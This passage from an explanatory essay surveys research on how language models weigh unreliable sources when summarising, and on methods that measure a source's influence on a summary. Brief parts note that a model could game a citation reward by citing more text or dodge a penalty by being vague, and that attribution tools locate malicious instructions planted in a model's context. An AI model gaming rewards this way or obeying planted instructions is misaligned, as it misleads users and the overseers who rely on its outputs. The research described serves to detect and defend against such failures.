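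In the other test, GPT-4 answered each question from a single web page, once with a background check on the site and once without. The researchers preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the answer without it in 26. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading, at 1.57 out of 5 compared with 2.58. Both prompts told GPT-4 to explain whether the user should trust the source, so that instruction can't account for the difference.

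The evidence that the checks improved understanding is weaker. The researchers said the answer with the check gave a better understanding in 69 comparisons and the answer without it in 56, with 95 ties. Schlichtkrull reports this difference as statistically significant, but with the ties set aside, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Because these researchers study fact-checking, they may also value such disclosures more than most readers do.

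Newer models have not made the checks much more complete. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) replaced the live searches with a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, so that other researchers could repeat the experiment. The paper tested eight models with and without these documents. GPT-4o mini did best, covering 29.9% of the volunteers' claims. On average, the documents raised the share of claims covered by only 0.9 percentage points, even though they included pages that the volunteers themselves had cited. GPT-5 mini gained the most, from 24.8% to 27.8%, and had the lowest error rate, about 5%.

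Two of the researchers also read 108 of the generated checks. Most were clear and relevant, but those on local newspapers contained little useful information. Of the 34 checks on local outlets, 71% scored at most 1 out of 3 for informativeness. One included the statement that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check, which is true of any newspaper that nobody has checked. The data void also affects information about sources, and it would have limited a check on the Brownsville website too.

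A background check also relies on sources that may be unreliable. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that checking those sources would require further checks, and so on without end. Disclosure can therefore help only readers who already trust some source.

### Weigh

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues that AI developers should write down norms for how models form and express beliefs, including when a source's identity should matter. Its case begins with experiments in which models rated the strength of identical political arguments attributed to different authors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

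In an exploratory round, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o rated arguments attributed to German and Swiss politicians and institutes. Claude's rating of an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing was 0.65 with no author and 0.60 when the supposed author was a leader of the centre-left SPD. Its explanation was that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance. In another conversation, its rating of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument supposedly came from Christian Lindner, a fiscally conservative former finance minister. This time Claude treated the surprising position as a reason to believe the argument. Most of these ratings came one after another in the same conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

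Loi then ran a larger study, with a design registered in advance and a separate request for each rating. It produced 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluator. GPT-6 Sol gave the clearest example:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

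College Republicans led by 0.28 on one argument and trailed by 0.02 on the other. If the model had preferred that group regardless of the argument, its advantage would have been similar on both, so the effect of a source depended on the argument attributed to it. GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator showed no such effect above 0.05, the size that Loi used as a reference point. Every argument in this study had a named author, so the results don't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or College Republicans' name raised it.

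Models could ignore who is speaking, which Loi calls the Platonic view. Loi accepts this for anything a model can inspect directly, such as a mathematical proof, which is valid whoever wrote it. But most of what a model reads is testimony that it can't check directly, so the speaker's identity is evidence. A tobacco executive's admission of health risks should count for more than the same statement from a campaigner, because the executive has more to lose by making it.

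Loi's alternative, the Liberal view, lets models take sources into account but requires them to show how. Loi writes that a source's credibility "may affect confidence in premises that depend on testimony". A model should separately assess how good the argument is, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the source said it. The model that gave CODEPINK a low score may have mixed these up, because it questioned whether the group had written the argument, which would be a good reason to doubt the attribution but not the argument.

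A defender of the Platonic view could reply that developers should write fixed rules for when a source matters. Loi answers that the consequences of speaking out vary too much between people and institutions for fixed rules to cover. This is plausible, but the Liberal view is hard to enforce without such rules. Loi accepts that two models could follow the same norms and reach different judgements, and leaves turning the norms into auditable standards for later.

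Loi gives no formula for weighing testimony, but probability theory has one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The last fraction measures how much more likely the source is to make the claim if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is high for a careful newspaper but close to 1 for fiction, because a novelist may invent an office or a grant programme whether or not a real one exists. Multiplying by a number close to 1 changes little, so weighing fan fiction gives nearly the same result as omitting it. The two rules give different results for sources that are unreliable but still carry some information.

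### An agency, a forum post and a short story

Suppose a user asks for a short factual summary of an invented agency, the Federal Dam Inspection Service. The model has three documents. According to an encyclopedia article, the service dates from 1971 and has six regional offices. In a forum post, someone who claims to work there says the Denver office will close in the spring. In a short story, an inspector answers the agency's emergency phone line, called Stillwater.

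| Rule | Denver closure (forum post) | Stillwater line (short story) |
|---|---|---|
| Omit | Absent | Absent |
| Disclose | "An anonymous forum user who claims to work for the service says its Denver office will close." | "A short story about the service gives it an emergency line called Stillwater." |
| Weigh | More likely than before, but still doubtful | No more likely than before |

All three rules allow the founding date and the six offices. The sentence about Stillwater, with its source disclosed, is honest but useless in a summary of a government agency. Disclosure is a way to present a doubtful claim, and the summarizer still has to decide whether the claim is worth including.

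Weighing the post doesn't settle whether to mention the closure. Suppose the model gives the closure a 10% chance before reading the post, and judges such a post four times as likely to appear if the closure is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%, which is too low to state the closure as a fact. If the model writes only that the service "may close its Denver office", it hides where the information came from, as Gemini did with the Climate Resilience Grant Program.

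The best summary here probably uses more than one rule. It leaves out Stillwater and mentions the rumour of the closure, with its source, only if the reader could use it. Someone with an appointment in Denver might want to know, but a student writing about the agency's history wouldn't.

**The forum post is the only source for a claim.** Suppose the poster writes that managers told inspectors to approve dams they had never visited. An encyclopedia wouldn't record this, and an honest employee might be the first person to reveal it. Omitting the post could remove the most important sentence in the three documents, but it would also protect the managers from an anonymous accusation that might be false.

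Weighing the anonymous post doesn't help much. Under Loi's norms, an employee's accusation against an employer can be more credible because the employee usually takes a risk in making it, but only if the attribution is genuine and the risk is real. An anonymous poster risks less, and nobody has confirmed that this one works for the agency. A background check wouldn't help much either, since it could describe the forum but not the person. The model can still report the accusation as unverified and add that neither of the other documents supports it. It should be more cautious if the post names individuals.

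When the user asks what the forum says, the forum is the best possible source, and a filter that always removed forum posts would return an empty answer. The model can assign a probability close to 100% to the claim that the post predicts a closure, and 31% to the claim that the closure will happen. It has to keep these two claims separate for the rest of the conversation. If the user then asks "So is Denver closing?", the model shouldn't treat its own report of the rumour as confirmation.

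**The encyclopedia is out of date.** Suppose the article with the six offices dates from 2016, and this month's forum post says there are now five. A model that always follows the more reputable source will give the ten-year-old number, even though both documents may be accurate for their own dates. The article's age should lower the model's confidence in the number of offices but not in the founding date, which can't change. A background check on the encyclopedia wouldn't reveal the problem because it describes the publisher, not the age of one article. The simplest solution is to give the dates: six offices in 2016, and five now according to an anonymous user who claims to work there.

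### Reliable about what?

A source's reliability also varies with the subject, which a single score for each source would not reflect. An inspector in Denver may know exactly how many dams the local office visited last month but nothing about the agency's national budget. Loi makes the same point with an oncologist and a nutritionist, who are not equally well placed to judge whether chemotherapy works.

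Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far six language models extend their trust from one subject to another. The models read about two people in an invented village who forecast a river's level each week. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, the likelihood of various explanations for village events, such as goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground as the cause of a summer fever. Each explanation had the support of one forecaster or neither.

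All the models trusted the better forecaster more about the river. Five of them also gave natural explanations 18 to 30 points more when the better forecaster supported them than when the weaker one did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. Llama 3.3 70B barely extended its trust to either kind of explanation.

Part of the gap could arise because the models rated spiritual explanations close to zero before anyone supported them, so weak support from the other forecaster could hardly lower them further. Guan therefore repeated the test with the model playing a villager in a place where people believe in spirits. The starting ratings rose well above zero, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster about 25 to 27 extra points on natural explanations and only 5 to 9 on spiritual ones. The gap was smaller in DeepSeek-V3 and disappeared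 in Qwen3.5 27B, so the low starting ratings may explain Qwen's earlier result.

When the better forecaster credited the forecasts to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, all six models gave that person less of an advantage on natural explanations, even though the record of correct forecasts was the same. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the advantage fell from 22.9 points to 7.9.

Limiting trust by subject is reasonable, but these models may have set the limits in the wrong place. Skill at predicting a river is little evidence of knowing whether goat pens cause fever, yet the models gave it a lot of weight. They seem to have treated "natural causes" as one subject, which is much broader than any real person's expertise.

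Another of Guan's experiments suggests that models can mistake the right vocabulary for expertise. The models rated meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. Human participants in an earlier study had found the physicist more credible, but the models favoured the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 comparisons. When Guan rewrote the statements with physics terms, still meaningless, the models favoured the physicist in 10 of 12. There were only two statements of each kind, so the effect may not hold for other wording. But a page that sounds expert would easily fool a summariser with this habit.

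### Written rules and how to test them

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to use good judgement about search results and documents, and to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". A model could follow this guidance by omitting a doubtful claim, disclosing its source or giving it less weight. The constitution is more specific about instructions inside such material, which Claude should treat as information and not as commands.

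OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also centres on a rule about instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding whose instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The Model Spec also sets default behaviours for honesty and factuality, according to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Its first version, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to assume that tool output contains "untrusted data" and not to obey instructions in it. This rule guards against prompt injection but not against a page that gives the wrong number of offices, because a false number isn't an instruction.

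*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes tests that could make such guidance more precise. Forethought wants public rankings of AI systems on what it calls epistemic virtues, such as calibration, clarity and lack of bias. The tests are still design ideas without results, but several would apply to summaries of doubtful sources.

A calibration test would check the probabilities a model assigns. If the model gives many rumours a 31% chance each, about 31% of them should turn out to be true. A test of precision, which Forethought calls "pedantic mode", would list every claim a careful reader could reasonably take from an answer and check each one against sources. This should catch a sentence like "the agency may also administer grants" if only a short story mentions the grants. Forethought also suggests tracking how reliable public figures are on each topic,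 which fits Guan's and Loi's points better than a single reputation score.

A "flip test" would swap the organisation or ideology attached to a position and measure whether the model's answer changes. Loi's study did much the same with College Republicans and CODEPINK. Forethought would use the test to find bias, but in Loi's view a change isn't always a fault. If a model gives a claim about dam inspections more weight when it comes from an inspector than from a novelist, it is using relevant evidence. Judging the result therefore also requires knowing whether the claim depends on the source's word and whether the source is in a position to know.

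## Measuring influence by removing or changing a source

A flip test changes the name attached to a claim. A tester can go further and measure a source's influence on a summary by removing the source, or changing one of its facts, and having the model write the summary again. The SMeL Test instead looks for facts that the summary shares with the source, which works because its subjects are invented. With a real agency or company, the model might have written the same sentence without seeing the document.

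### Counting summaries with and without the source

The tester picks something to look for, usually a fact that only the doubtful source supplies, and keeps the request, the other documents and the model's settings the same. The model then writes many summaries with the source in its context and many without it, because its wording is partly random and two summaries from the same context can differ. A person or a grader model marks which summaries contain the fact. The source's influence is the share of summaries containing the fact when the source is included, minus the share when it isn't.

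In an invented example, a fan fiction story mentions that an agency awards grants. Grants appear in 30 of 100 summaries written with the story in the context and in 2 of 100 written without it. The model occasionally guesses that the agency awards grants because many agencies do. The story's influence is 28 percentage points, with a margin of about 9 points for sampling error. If 25 of the 100 summaries without the story had mentioned grants, the difference would be only 5 points, with a margin of about 12, and the tester couldn't tell whether the story had any effect.

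A test like this would show how often Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a vague sentence about grants with no fan fiction in its context. It would only give a rate, so if about 2 of the 30 summaries in the invented example would have mentioned grants anyway, we couldn't identify those 2 from the counts.

The tester can also measure changes in emphasis, for example by counting how many words describe the violence in summaries of a crime written with and without a lurid 4chan post among the sources.

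Deleting a document also shortens the context and moves the other documents, which matters because some models favour whichever source comes first or last. Replacing the document with filler of the same length avoids most of this problem.

### Changing one number

In another version of the test, the tester keeps the source and changes only a number in it. Suppose a company claims on its website to have 850 employees, and the tester changes this to 640. If the summaries switch from 850 to 640, the figure came from the website. The document's length, style and position stay the same, so they can't explain the difference.

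This version also detects when the model has blended a source's number with others. A model that averages three estimates of 10 and a worthless one of 40 writes 17.5. If the tester raises the 40 to 80, it writes 27.5. The summary's number rose by 10 when the source's rose by 40, so the source had a quarter of the weight. The Source Preference Index, used in the experiment in the next section, measures this kind of movement on a scale from 0 to 1.

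The new number has to be about as believable as the old one. A model that accepts 850 employees might reject 85,000 as implausible, and the test would then measure the model's judgment of plausibility instead of the source's influence. The tester also has to remove the source to learn whether it is the reason the summary mentions employees at all, because changing the number can't show that.

### The leave-one-out score

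Counting takes hundreds of summaries for each source. A cheaper method uses one summary and the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. If Y is the summary, the leave-one-out score of source i is

log p(Y | all sources) − log p(Y | all sources except i)

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in Y gives p(Y). The model doesn't have to write anything new, because it only calculates how likely it would have been to write the existing text. If a sentence has a probability of 0.20 with the source and 0.01 without it, the score is the natural logarithm of 0.20/0.01, or about 3. A score of 0 means the source made no difference, and a negative score means the source made the text less likely.

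The score depends on exact wording. Removing a source may lower the probability of a summary only because the summary reuses a phrase from it, even if a summary generated without the source would contain the same facts in other words. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, whereas counting requires only the text it generates.

Researchers can score a single sentence by holding the earlier part of the summary fixed. But if the opening sentence names the Climate Resilience Grant Program, later sentences about it remain likely even without the fan fiction, because the name is already in the text. Researchers should therefore measure the fan fiction's influence at the first mention.

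### Two copies of the same falsehood

Suppose pages A and B carry the same false claim, and either page is enough for the model to repeat it. If the tester removes only one page, the claim stays in the summary because of the other. Both pages therefore get a leave-one-out score of 0, although removing both would make the claim disappear.

Copies are common on the web, and the satirical article about eating rocks was one of them. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which one text truthfully gives the release date of a television series and another orders the model to output the same date. Removing either one barely changes the answer, so leave-one-out would measure little influence from the planted instruction.

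Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle copies better. The tester adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each source contributes when added. If two pages make the same claim, the one added first contributes the whole claim and the other contributes nothing. Each page comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

For n sources, the Shapley value of source i is

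φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of sources other than i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The value v(S) is the result when the model has only the sources in S, for example the probability that it repeats the claim. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the sources in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

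Shapley values have a blind spot of their own. Wang and colleagues give the example of two texts, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", which together support the conclusion that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither is enough alone. If v is 1 when the model reaches the conclusion and 0 otherwise, the two methods give these scores:

| Case | Leave-one-out scores of A and B | Shapley values of A and B |
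|---|---|---|
| Either page is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| The claim needs both pages | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Removing page A would stop a claim that needs both pages, but not a claim that either page can support alone. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them whether removing page A would help.

For active filtering, removing all the unreliable sources at once is often simpler, because it takes only one comparison, however many copies there are. Claims found only in the unreliable pages will disappear from the summary, while claims that also appear in a reliable page can stay, which is the goal of active filtering. Shapley values are still useful for finding out which of the unreliable pages affected the summary.

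They also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs a summary for every combination of at least one source, or 2ⁿ − 1 summaries for n sources. Google's AI Overviews cited a median of eight sources in Xu and colleagues' audit, which would require 255 summaries. The largest number cited was 32, which would require about 4.3 billion.

### Random removals and a fitted line

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to estimate influence with far fewer calculations. It defines "context attribution" as the task of finding the parts of the context that led a model to write a particular statement.

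ContextCite usually treats each sentence of the context as a source. It removes a random selection of sentences, with each sentence having an even chance of staying, and calculates the probability p of the model's original response. It converts p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1 and a straight line can. After repeating this with other random selections, it fits a linear model:

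predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed and 0 if it was removed, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's influence score. The fitting method sets many weights to zero, which works well because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 removals.

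Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries of news articles and on two sets of questions. With 32 removals, it did at least as well as the alternatives, including leave-one-out. When they hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The random selections sometimes leave out both A and B, so two copies of a falsehood can get weights above zero. But the linear model can't exactly represent "either page is enough" because it adds up separate weights.

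Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. The links in an AI answer are supposed to show support, so checking them doesn't measure influence. A page can support a sentence that the model would have written without it, and a misread page can lead the model to write a sentence that the page doesn't support.

### Grouping sources to save work

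TracLLM reduces computation by scoring texts in groups. To find the 5 most influential texts among 200, it starts with 10 groups of 20, scores each group and keeps the 5 highest-scoring groups. It then splits each of those in half and repeats the process until every group contains one text. In one test, it found 89% of the malicious texts planted in an attack. Wang and colleagues also report that it can find joke comments like the one behind Google's advice to put glue on pizza.

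In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) propose that platforms pay writers according to how much their documents improve a summary. Their method, Cluster Shapley, groups documents with similar content, calculates a Shapley value for each group, and divides that value equally among the group's documents.

One test used Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions about each. For every question, GPT-4o summarised the eight most relevant reviews and scored the summary for usefulness. Repeating this for all 255 combinations of those reviews cost about $1.30 a question. At that price, a search engine with 400 million queries a month would pay $520 million a month.

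One question was about the quality of a wireless controller. The most valuable review, at 1.83, compared the controller with a worse one from eBay. The least valuable, at 0.17, was mostly about quick shipping and a grandson who loved his present. Grouping the eight reviews into six clusters reduced the number of combinations from 255 to 63, and the resulting estimates differed from the exact values by 0.04 on average. Two reviews that praised the low price had exact values of 0.59 and 0.53, and the estimate for both was 0.58.

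Across all 48 questions, the most detailed grouping is accurate but saves little:

| Method | Average error | Cost compared with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every review | Over 150% | Almost nothing |
| Share by relevance to the question | 32% | Almost nothing |
| Cluster Shapley, coarse groups | 26% | 2% |
| Cluster Shapley, finer groups | 12% | 60% |

These values measure usefulness, which differs somewhat from the influence that matters for active filtering. A believable falsehood could make a summary seem more helpful and so give its source a high value. Ye and Yoganarasimhan allow any scoring rule, so a tester could replace usefulness with the probability that a false claim appears. Grouping sources would still be risky, because two company profiles that differ only in listing 85 or 850 employees might be put in the same cluster and given the same score, even though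 only one has the wrong number.

### Leave-one-out with fewer calls

Leave-one-out needs a separate calculation for every source, so it is slow when the sources are thousands of sentences or words in a long context. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds this up, partly by using a smaller model in place of the original, but smaller models match the original's scores less closely. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues' *TokenShapley* (2025) traces single words and numbers in an answer to their sources. It calculates Shapley values for a simpler predictor built from the context, so it doesn't directly measure what the language model would do if a source were missing.

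In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved that the number of calls to the model needn't grow with the number of sources. Their algorithm can partly hide a source from the model, using a setting between 0 (fully visible) and 1 (fully hidden). It adjusts many of these settings together in random directions and measures how the response's probability begins to change. It then uses these measurements to estimate the effect of hiding each source completely.

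For a permitted error ε, the number of calls grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε. Halving the permitted error therefore slightly more than doubles the number of calls, but adding sources doesn't increase it beyond that limit. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can use fewer calls by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee assumes stability, which means that when the model's response to the settings is written as a series of increasingly complicated terms, those terms shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues checked the first four terms in a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with 12 short passages in its context. One passage described a ceramic coating that turns blue when hot, and the question was which colour it turns. The terms did shrink, and the estimates varied less than those of an older method. The researchers call the experiment a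 proof of concept, and with only 12 passages, testing each one directly may be faster. The algorithm also shares the main weakness of the leave-one-out scores it estimates, which is that two copies of a falsehood would still score 0.

### When the model already knows the claim

Removing a page doesn't remove what the model learned in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested how much this knowledge affects ContextCite, TracLLM, AttriBoT and TokenShapley. They trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then used 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from elsewhere.

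If a method's scores depended only on the passages, its ranking of them should have stayed about the same after the extra training. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The three methods that use the probability of the response also tended to give lower scores after training. When the researchers used the scores to guess which passages the model had already learned from, the guesses were right about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance, with a best result of 52%.

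Trinh and colleagues consider a low score for a passage that supports the answer an error. That criticism is fair if the score is meant to identify evidence. But the low score is correct as a measure of influence, because the model would have given the same answer without the passage.

A score near 0 is still ambiguous, which matters for filtering. The page may be irrelevant, or the model may have already learned the same claims in training. If a hoax was in the training data, a page repeating it may have no measurable influence, and the summary will be false anyway. The scores also apply only to the model version tested. A newer model may have been trained on the page, and the page's influence could then fall to zero without the summary improving.

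### Turning influence into a penalty

A developer who can measure influence can also penalise it. A simple version subtracts the influence of the unreliable sources from a summary's quality score:

score = quality − λ × max(0, influence)

The influence here is log p(Y | all sources) − log p(Y | reliable sources only), and λ scales the penalty. The "max(0, …)" prevents negative influence from raising the score. Without it, a model could score higher by writing things that the unreliable source makes less likely, such as the opposite of the source's claims, and the source would still shape the summary.

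Suppose, with invented numbers, that a draft mentioning the fan-fiction grants has a quality of 8 and an influence of 6, and a draft without them has a quality of 7 and an influence of 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the draft with the grants scores 5 and the other scores 6.75. A system could write several drafts and show the user the highest-scoring one. Such pairs could also be used to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring draft.

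The nearest precedent is a method for improving citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a model for citing the sentences that its statements depend on. If r is a statement, C the whole context and E the cited sentences, the reward is

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward is high when the cited sentences alone make the statement likely and the rest of the context alone does not. It is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it needs no human labels.

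Chuang and colleagues used the reward to choose among ten possible citations for each statement and, separately, to train the model. Average citation F1, which combines how complete and how accurate the citations are, rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection, 77.9 with training, and 79.1 with both. On summaries of government reports, the score rose from 84.5 to 89.2.

SelfCite rewards a citation when the cited text influences the statement, while a filtering penalty would lower a summary's score when an unreliable source influences it. The penalty is also harder to satisfy, because the model has to change the statement itself, whereas SelfCite can keep the statement and change its citation.

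Chuang and colleagues found that citations with high rewards tended to be slightly longer, so a model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. They removed this advantage by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the losing examples. The obvious way for a model to avoid a filtering penalty is to be vague, which would also lower its hallucination rate on SMeL. The quality score would have to reward specific facts from the reliable sources, or the model would learn to say very little.

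Trinh and colleagues warn against treating influence scores as direct evidence in rewards like SelfCite's, because the scores also depend on what the model already knows. A penalty based on these scores would have the same problem, since it would punish a model for repeating a falsehood from a page but not one it had learned in training.

### Systems trained to discount bad sources

Several systems train models to be more careful with sources, but none of those below measures how much an unreliable source changed a summary and penalises the model for it. The closest, *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), trains a model to decide when another source should change its answer.

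The first training method tested was a common one that uses a single setting to control how readily a model accepts correction. Turning the setting up raised the rate at which the model followed a reliable source from 0% to 97%. It also lowered the rate at which the model rejected a worthless source, one that is right only half the time, from 85% to 0%. The training examples didn't depend on whether a source was reliable, so the model could only learn to follow sources more or less readily in general.

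Yang and Yeung then added reliability to the examples. A source contradicts the model's answer and states the probability r that the source is right. By Bayes' rule, a model with confidence p in its own answer should change it only when r is greater than p. With 70% confidence, the odds in favour of the model's answer are 7 to 3. A contradiction from a source that is right 75% of the time divides those odds by 3, leaving 7 to 9, so the model should switch. With 80% confidence, the odds start at 4 to 1 and the same contradiction leaves them at 4 to 3, so the model should keep its answer.

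A small Qwen model made the right decision 64% of the time before training on such cases, and 72% when it only received instructions. Its accuracy rose to 84% after training that showed it a correct and an incorrect response and rewarded it for preferring the correct one. Training it only to imitate correct answers lowered its accuracy to 50%.

Training also taught the model to believe what a source said about its own reliability. When an independent audit gave one figure and the source claimed another, the model followed the audit in only 25% of cases, down from 46% before training. This would be a serious weakness on the web. The fake Brownsville website, for example, advertised an industry award. Yang and Yeung tested the model on short answers, so it is unclear whether the skill would carry over to summaries.

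Other systems act before or after the model writes:

- *Beyond Belief* (2026) trains a model to take no action, such as sending a payment, when a message contains misinformation. All 249 misinformation examples teach the same refusal, and the training mixes in genuine requests. A model that refuses to act could still repeat the message in a summary.
- *SEEDS* (2026) penalises a search agent for opening unhelpful documents. In one of its two sets of questions, any document that contains the right answer counts as helpful, even if it comes from a joke page.
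- *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) moves low-credibility documents down the search results before the model reads them. It requires no training of the model, but its tests assume that labels correctly identify the type of source.
- *ConflictScore* (2026) scores how a response handles contradictory documents and treats them all equally. In a first trial, having a model judge the documents' trustworthiness before it rewrote its answers raised accuracy from 85.03 to 85.19.

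Jiang and colleagues also use a form of leave-one-out to decide which sources to remove before the model writes a summary. A later section explains this method.

### What a penalty could wrongly punish

An unreliable source may share a true fact with a reliable one. Suppose an encyclopedia and a forum post both say that an agency was founded in 1971. The date appears in 60% of summaries when the model is given only the encyclopedia, and in 80% when it is given both documents. The forum post's measured influence is 20 percentage points, so penalizing that influence would penalize the model for including a correct date from a reliable source.

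A developer could fix this by penalising only claims that no reliable document supports. The summary could then include the founding date without penalty, but the developer would lose one of the main advantages of measuring influence, which is that it can detect a source's effect on emphasis. If a 4chan post causes a summary to spend half its length on violence, the penalty would miss this if the newspaper also reports every fact in the summary.

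The fix doesn't help when an unreliable source is the only one that reports a true fact. The anonymous forum post about managers approving unvisited dams would strongly influence any summary that mentioned the accusation, and the penalty would be the same whether the poster was lying or telling the truth.

The penalty could also discourage honest wording. "An anonymous forum user says that managers approved dams unseen" would get a large penalty because it would be extremely unlikely without the forum post. "Some inspections may have fallen short" would get a small one because it could appear in a summary of almost any inspection agency. The model would thus learn to write vague sentences like the one Gemini wrote about grants. The penalty would also apply to a warning that a company's website appears to be fake, because the model can only give that warning after reading the website. Exempting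 claims that name their source would help, as would switching the penalty off when the user asks what the forum says.

Training could also easily go too far in the other direction. Yang and Yeung's single setting shows how a model can learn to reject bad sources by ignoring good ones, and such a model would score well on a test that contains only false claims. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends testing the same question with a verified update, with a plausible false one, and with too little evidence to decide. The tester should then report both how often the model rightly changes its answer and how often it wrongly does.

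A similar test for summaries could give the same forum user a claim that is true in half the cases and false in the rest. A reliable document would confirm the claim in some cases, contradict it in others, and not mention it in the remainder. The tester would count how many false claims and how many true ones the penalty removes.

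## Fabricated statistics among four conflicting sources

A mathematically impossible statistic is evidence that its source is unreliable, and a model can detect it by checking the arithmetic, without a label or a second source. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley tested whether models use this kind of evidence when they combine several sources that disagree. The models usually gave the impossible statistics a lot of weight, including some that they could identify as wrong when they saw the claim alone.

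### The workplace thread

The model plays an AI assistant in a company's group chat. In one version, an investment team wants to know the customer retention rate (the share of customers who stay) of a firm called Aurex. Four sources give a figure. A senior colleague offers a guess, another colleague passes on one figure from a bank and one from a company that knows Aurex's business, and an analyst on the team reports the result of a statistical model. The senior colleague then asks the assistant to give its best estimate as a single number with a brief explanation.

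Each source gives either a high or a low figure. The analyst's is 75% or 49%, and the others range from 80% to 85% or from 45% to 48%. Pradhan and Goley varied these independently, so the analyst sometimes had support and sometimes stood alone. They also wrote the analyst's message in six ways:

| Presentation | What the analyst adds to "75% retention" |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Nothing except that a model produced it |
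| Sound method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for testing several customer groups |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, plus a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, plus an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Unsuitable method | Technical terms that don't fit the task, such as a "heteroskedasticity adjustment" |
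| Unsuitable method with statistics | The same, plus an R² of 0.89, a measure of how well a model fits its data |

The other two versions have the same structure. In one, a marketing team wants to know how much revenue an advertising campaign earned per dollar spent. In the other, a county health department needs to know what share of residents are infected with a fictional virus.

With further variations, such as whether a source has a conflict of interest, there are 2,304 combinations for each subject. Pradhan and Goley collected 20 estimates for each combination, or 138,240 per model across all subjects. The six main models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Runs with reasoning switched off and with other versions of OLMo brought the total to more than one million trials.

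### An interval barely wider than one customer

A retention rate of 75% among 2,400 customers has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400), or about 1.7 percentage points, by the formula used earlier for the SMeL failure rates. The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is 0.06 percentage points wide, which is nearly 60 times too narrow and would require a sample of about 8 million customers.

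An even quicker check is to convert the interval into customers. One customer out of 2,400 is 0.042 percentage points, so the interval implies the analyst knows the rate to within about one and a half customers. If the 2,400 accounts were Aurex's entire customer base, the analyst could count who had stayed and would have no sampling error to report.

The errors in the other subjects take more knowledge to spot. The marketing experiment compares 14 regions, and its p-value changes from 0.006 to 0.00003. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which measures how often a result this large would appear if the regions had been divided differently. Fourteen regions can be divided into two groups of fixed sizes in at most 3,432 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.0003. In the health version, the impossible statistic is a correlation of 0.97 instead of 0.71. Measurement errors in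 the wastewater and clinical data limit the correlation to somewhere between 0.62 and 0.75, and the highest published values are around 0.87.

### The Source Preference Index

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index (SPI):

SPI = (estimate − others' mean) / (analyst's figure − others' mean)

An SPI of 0 means the model gave the mean of the other three sources, and an SPI of 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. If the model gives all four sources equal weight, as in the earlier example where it answered 17.5, the SPI is 0.25.

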